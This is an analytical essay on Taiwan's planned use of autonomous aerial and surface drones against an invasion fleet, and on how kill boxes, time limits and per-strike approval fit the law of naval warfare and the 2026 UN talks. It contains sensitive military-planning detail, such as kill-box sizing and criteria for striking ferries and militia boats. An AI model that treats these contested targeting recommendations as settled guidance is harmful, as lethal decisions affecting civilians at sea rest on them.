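Just Security describes the Altius drones that Taiwan has bought as technically able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, the chief executive of Anduril, which makes them, said that the operator had to decide on each attack. Public accounts of the sale don't establish whether software enforces that step in Taiwan's version or only procedure requires it. Taiwan would need Anduril's help to remove a software restriction, but its commanders could drop a procedural one on the first day of a war.

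The memorandum also requires the US government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American troops depend on. That protection does not extend to Taiwan, which would have to get Anduril, Auterion and Shield AI to promise in its own contracts not to disable its systems.

Taiwan's rules are harder to establish. Its legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, which sets out general principles such as human autonomy, safety and accountability. Even if the act applied fully to the armed forces, an officer could not determine from such broad principles whether a drone may search a kill box alone. Taiwan's defense ministry does not appear to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether the ministry reviews autonomous weapons separately from other weapons. Taiwan is not a UN member and has no seat in the UN talks on such weapons, so it has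 had less occasion than most governments to state a position there.

The weapons Taiwan has bought and built are better evidence of its position than the act. The radar-homing Chien Hsiang would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition, so Taiwan has evidently accepted that a machine may choose among enemy radars. Letting one choose among ships is a bigger step, because a drone with a camera could mistake an ordinary merchant ship for a target, while a Chien Hsiang would not be drawn to a ship that has no air-defense radar.

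Before it signs contracts for drone boats, Taiwan's navy needs to decide whether people or software will choose their targets, because the answer affects the boats' sensors, software and tests. The two requirements reported from the tender, swarming and a range of 44 km, could be met either way. The navy should also decide what a boat does when it loses its link, and the sentence the Pentagon dropped in 2023 would be a good starting point. Taiwan could apply that sentence to boats near the coast, where fishing vessels are common and people on shore may still be able to help. It could let boats sent into the outer zone choose their own targets only with a commander's written approval.

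## Human control over strikes on ships and the law at sea

Once a drone has lost its link, nobody can call off its attack, but people can control it by limiting in advance where, when and what it may strike. Navies have long controlled mines and torpedoes this way, and the law of naval warfare developed partly in response to those weapons.

### What a commander can decide before launch

A commander can limit the area and duration of an attack, the class of target and the number of weapons, and can decide when a drone must disarm itself. Almost the same list appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

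The area matters most, but a kill box has to be much bigger than the fleet inside it. If the fleet is spread over 20 km and may be up to 7 km from its predicted position when the drones arrive, the box has to be 34 km across. If the drones' own navigation is off by 4 km, ships up to 4 km outside the box are at risk too, so the dangerous water is 42 km across, more than four times the area the fleet occupies. A more recent report of the fleet's position would shrink the box, so good scouting protects neutral ships and saves drones.

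A short time limit helps because other vessels can enter the box. If one enters every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one entering is about 10 percent in one hour and 45 percent in six.

The class of target can be as broad as any ship over 60 m or as narrow as one type of landing ship, though a narrow class protects other vessels only if the software can recognize that type. The number of strikes is easy to limit, since a one-way drone can strike only once.

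In 1907 states agreed that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them, and that torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. Those rules don't cover aerial drones. A drone with a range of 300 km would run out of fuel 100 minutes after launch, but it would still need a mechanism to make its warhead safe when it fell into the sea.

### What approval of each strike adds

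The table compares these limits with a person's approval of each strike over a working link.

| Situation | Limits set before launch | Approval of each strike |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral ship is outside the kill box | Safe if the drone navigates accurately | Safe if the person recognizes it |
| A neutral ship enters the box after launch | At risk | Safe if the person recognizes it |
| A ferry may or may not be carrying troops | Depends on what the commander knew at launch | Depends on what the person knows now |
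| A crew shows a white flag | The drone attacks anyway | The person can break off |
| The two sides agree to a ceasefire | Drones stop when their time runs out | The person can break off |
| The PLA jams the link | The attack goes ahead | The attack fails |
| Twenty drones arrive at once | No extra work | Less time for each decision |

Approval deals better with anything that changes after launch, but people make mistakes even when their equipment works. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a fighter. The captain approved the shot, which killed all 290 people on board. An operator with 20 seconds to identify a blurred ship on video could easily make a similar mistake.

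### When a ship becomes a lawful target

An attacker has three legal duties. Distinction requires aiming only at combatants and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. Precautions require doing everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

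The San Remo Manual of 1994, written by a group of lawyers and naval officers, applies these duties to the sea. Many navies use it as a guide, though it isn't a treaty. Under the manual, a merchant ship is a civilian object until its conduct makes it a military objective. It becomes one if it carries enemy troops, lays mines, gathers intelligence for the enemy's forces or sails in convoy with enemy warships. A merchant ship that carries troops is also a lawful target under the Newport Manual of 2023, a newer restatement of the law from the US Naval War College, and under the US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022).

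Unlike San Remo, the US handbook allows attacks on ships that help sustain the enemy's war effort, which could include a tanker whose cargo pays for the war. That difference would matter more in a long blockade than in a landing.

China would probably call the war an internal matter. The three duties apply in civil wars too, but the rules on neutral shipping developed for wars between states, so China might dispute Taiwan's right to use them.

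A requisitioned ferry carrying a tank battalion is as lawful a target as a landing ship. If it carried 500 soldiers and a civilian crew of 50, the crew's likely deaths would count under proportionality but would hardly outweigh the advantage of stopping the battalion. The ferry would remain a lawful target while returning empty for another load. China has had standards since 2015 for building civilian ships that its military can use, but a ferry does not become a lawful target merely because it could carry tanks.

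**Militia boats.** The law has long protected small coastal fishing boats, but they lose that protection once they take part in hostilities. A militia boat that scouts or carries decoys for the fleet is therefore a lawful target. A 1907 convention forbids states to use fishing boats for military purposes while keeping their peaceful appearance. If the PLA did so, it would endanger real fishing crews, but Taiwan would still have to try to tell militia boats from real fishing boats.

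**Neutral merchant ships.** Taiwan could legally attack a neutral ship that was carrying Chinese troops or sailing in convoy with Chinese warships. A neutral ship suspected only of breaching a blockade must get a warning and a chance to stop before it is attacked. A drone without a link to its operator can't give that warning or send anyone aboard to search, so it is unsuitable for use against such a ship.

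**Hospital ships.** Nobody may attack a hospital ship that is doing its proper work. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires its owner to notify the other side at least ten days before using it, and to paint it white with dark red crosses. A misused ship loses its protection only after ignoring a warning. China's best-known hospital ship, the Peace Ark, is 178 m long, so a minimum target length of 60 m would not spare it, and an infrared camera might not show the crosses. But the notification must describe the ship, so Taiwan could train its software to avoid that particular ship. Under the convention, hospital ships act at their own risk during and after a battle, so an accidental hit would not necessarily be a crime.

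**Surrender and shipwreck.** A crew can surrender by hauling down its flag, stopping its engines or showing a white flag, and attacking the ship after that is illegal. People in the water or in lifeboats are also protected unless they keep fighting. A drone could easily ignore lifeboats because they are small, but a burning ship still looks like a ship while its crew is abandoning it. CNAS assumed that half of all hits would be on ships that had already been hit. Many of those ships could still fight, but some of the later drones could kill people who were trying to get off.

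The convention also requires both sides to search for survivors after a battle. Taiwan could hardly send rescue boats 80 km out under fire, but it could avoid firing the next salvo into an area where Chinese boats were clearly picking up survivors.

### Attacking every ship in a declared zone

Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones in the outer zone to attack any ship approaching Taiwan. The government could declare the area dangerous and warn ships to leave, but the declaration alone would not make every ship there a lawful target. Under the San Remo Manual, the same law applies inside a zone as outside it. Under the US handbook, too, a protected ship does not lose its protection merely by entering one.

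In the best-known judgment on the question, after the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, broke the law by ordering them to sink neutral merchant ships without warning in declared zones. It did not base any of his sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare, partly because Britain had ordered its own forces to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, and the US had fought an unrestricted submarine campaign in the Pacific. Navies can cite the Allies' conduct to defend such zones, despite the ruling on neutral ships.

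A declared zone would still help Taiwan act lawfully. Neutral ships that heard the warning would leave, so a ship that stayed would be more likely to belong to the invasion. The San Remo Manual accepts zones as an exceptional measure if they are no larger and last no longer than military need requires, the government announces them publicly, and neutral ships keep safe passage where possible. Most ships passing through the strait could go east of Taiwan instead.

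Under the rule on convoys, a merchant ship sailing with Chinese warships is a lawful target whatever it carries. Attacking every ship in the formation except hospital ships is therefore much easier to justify than attacking every ship in the Taiwanese half of the strait. The legal case for attacking any ship in a kill box depends on keeping the box close to the fleet.

The warning has to come early enough for merchant ships to leave the zone. A merchant ship at 22 km/h needs about four and a half hours to travel 100 km out of a zone, while a Chinese fleet could cross the strait in about six hours. If Taiwan waited until the fleet sailed, some ships might still be inside when the first drones arrived, as the Jagvivek was during the 1988 missile test. Preparations for an invasion would probably be visible for days or weeks, so Taiwan could draft the warning in that time and issue it as the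 fleet assembled.

An attack on every ship in a box would probably be lawful if the box followed the fleet closely, neutral ships had had time to leave, recent reports showed few or none remaining, and the drones excluded hospital ships and small boats. It would almost certainly be unlawful if the commander knew that 20 of the 100 vessels inside were neutral. The hardest case is when two neutral ships remain among 82 vessels. The attack's lawfulness would then depend on whether the commander knew about them or could have found out, and whether the attackers could feasibly have avoided them.

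### Is control in advance enough?

Those who think so can point to weapons that navies already use. The crew that fires a Harpoon missile does not approve the ship its seeker locks onto, and no one monitors which ship sets off a mine. They argue that if a commander may lawfully use such weapons after studying the area, a drone with the same limits should not need a stricter rule.

A drone searches for longer and over more water than a missile, so more can change after launch, which weakens the comparison between them. Mines are also a worrying precedent. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross treats mines as primitive autonomous weapons and notes that governments eventually restricted or banned many of them because they harmed civilians. Defenders of control in advance can reply that the worst of that harm came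 from land mines that stayed active for years, a problem avoided by a drone that disarms itself within two hours.

The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. The commander must therefore judge at that moment whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Governments disagree about when an attack begins, but this reading is sensible because nobody will make a decision later. The ICRC's reading does not rule out weapons that nobody can recall, though the ICRC wants such weapons to have a reliable way to destroy or disarm themselves, and a backup in case that fails.

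The ICRC also argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The same drone could therefore be lawful in one zone and unlawful in another. Taiwan may have no way to get a person's approval for a strike 70 km from shore. But a pilot on the beach can see boats 3 km away, so sending a drone to choose among them by itself would be much harder to defend.

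More controversially, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as warships, tanks and military radars. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that a bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but may have returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. The same could happen with a ferry carrying soldiers.

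This limit would weaken Taiwan's defense more than any other the ICRC proposes. Drones could still search for warships and landing ships, but not for requisitioned ferries or militia boats, which would give the PLA a reason to put even more of its troops on ferries. The ICRC could reply that people could still attack those ferries with missiles or piloted drones. That is a fair answer near the beach, where pilots have links to their drones, but a much weaker one in the outer zone if Taiwan runs short of missiles.

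A sensible compromise would let a drone attack a ferry only if it was in a formation that scouts had recently seen sailing with warships. A ferry in such a formation would be unlikely to have returned to civilian use. This would not meet the ICRC's proposed rule, but it would address much of the reason for it.

The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects a commander cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A strict reading could exclude any neural network, because even its developers often can't explain why it labeled one ship a tanker and another a ferry. Supporters of such software can answer that a commander needs to know how often it fails and under what conditions, which tests can show. That argument depends on the quality of the tests, and nobody has published any for drones searching for a real fleet under jamming. The ICRC's warning about swarms whose behavior emerges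 unpredictably applies less to the simple auction described earlier, because all the drones follow one fixed rule.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate all others. A drone that recognizes ships would kill sailors and soldiers, but it does not target people in the sense of matching a human shape. The ban would therefore cover it only if a kill box and a time limit do not amount to meaningful human control. The group's best argument is that armies tend to loosen such limits under pressure. A government facing invasion would be tempted to enlarge the box and extend the time limit, leaving far more of the targeting decisions to the same software.

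*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay published by the Modern War Institute, argues for human judgment from a soldier's experience. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy at one spot. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have spotted contradictions in the reports, but that machines should inform such decisions, not make them, because they compute probabilities and don't understand what they see.

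The story is an odd basis for the argument, since the human made the mistake. But Ramos immediately told a commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's, which no machine could have done in the same sense. The essay is also about close combat on land, and Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean.

During an invasion, the strait would be cluttered but still simpler than a city street, because it has no houses or crowds and commanders can warn ships to leave. Ramos's argument is therefore strongest near the beach, where small boats look alike and some may be carrying survivors, and weakest for strikes on a formation far from shore.

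### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

In early September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported it and called it a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress delegates had made. The ICRC had said much the same about the draft in August, but objected that the draft did not ban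 weapons that target people and no longer limited other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

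Instead, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC 2026). Even if the group finishes on time, a binding protocol could hardly take effect before 2029, so existing law would apply to a war in the next two years.

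Taiwan is outside the UN, so it cannot join the convention or vote on its text. China can do both, and it has a veto because decisions require consensus. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop once started and learning to do more than people expect. A drone that can't be recalled but has fixed software and eventually runs out of fuel would probably fall outside that ban, as would many Chinese weapons.

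A new protocol would not bind Taiwan as a treaty, though customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states, would still apply. Taiwan could also adopt the protocol's rules on its own. It did something similar with antipersonnel mines. Although it could not join the international ban, it passed a law restricting them in 2006, and in 2013 it finished clearing its old minefields on Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups near the Chinese coast. A public rule on kill boxes and disarming would let neutral shipping companies know what to expect and give Taiwan some say in a debate from which it is otherwise absent. However, it would also reveal to the PLA which vessels the drones would spare.

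### Stopping drones after a ceasefire

A weapon without a communications link may keep attacking after its government has stopped fighting. On 7 May 1945, a German submarine sank two merchant ships off Scotland, three days after Dönitz had ordered the submarines to cease attacks. Its commander said he had never received the order.

Aerial drones pose the smallest problem for a ceasefire. A drone with 100 minutes of fuel will be down within two hours of the last launch, so negotiators could set the ceasefire to begin two hours after launches stop. A drone boat with a range of 750 km could travel for 15 hours at 50 km/h. Underwater drones that lie in wait for ships might stay active for days or longer, out of radio contact. They need timers more than the other drones do, and perhaps also orders to surface regularly and listen for a recall.

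For drones above the water, sending a recall is easier than approving an attack, because a recall can be a short coded broadcast that requires no video in return. The PLA would also have good reason to turn off its jammers after agreeing to a ceasefire. But during the fighting it might send fake recalls, so the drones would have to accept only an authenticated code. A drone that never received the code would remain dangerous until its timer ran out.

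### Who answers for a mistaken sinking

If a Taiwanese drone sank a neutral tanker, the blame could fall on the officer who drew the kill box, the crew that launched the drone, the engineers who trained the software or the officials who approved it, and each could blame the others. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns of an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide. Under the UN draft, none of them could blame the drone itself, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

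That sentence doesn't settle which person is responsible. A commander who knew neutral ships filled the box and launched anyway could be prosecuted for a war crime. An honest and reasonable mistake would usually not be a crime, whether a person or a drone made it. The US did not court-martial anyone for shooting down the Iranian airliner, though in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

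Compensation would be harder to get from Taiwan by legal means. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states, and most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so the tanker's owners would probably depend on Taiwan's own courts or a voluntary payment. Taiwan would have a strong interest in paying, since it would need neutral countries' ships and goodwill.

Investigators would also have little wreckage and probably none of the drone's pictures. Taiwan could preserve evidence by recording, before each launch, the limits of the drone's box, who set them, the latest reports of shipping inside the box, and the drone's software version. Investigators could then tell whether the officer had ignored a known ship, or whether the drone had left its box or attacked something its developers had programmed it to avoid.
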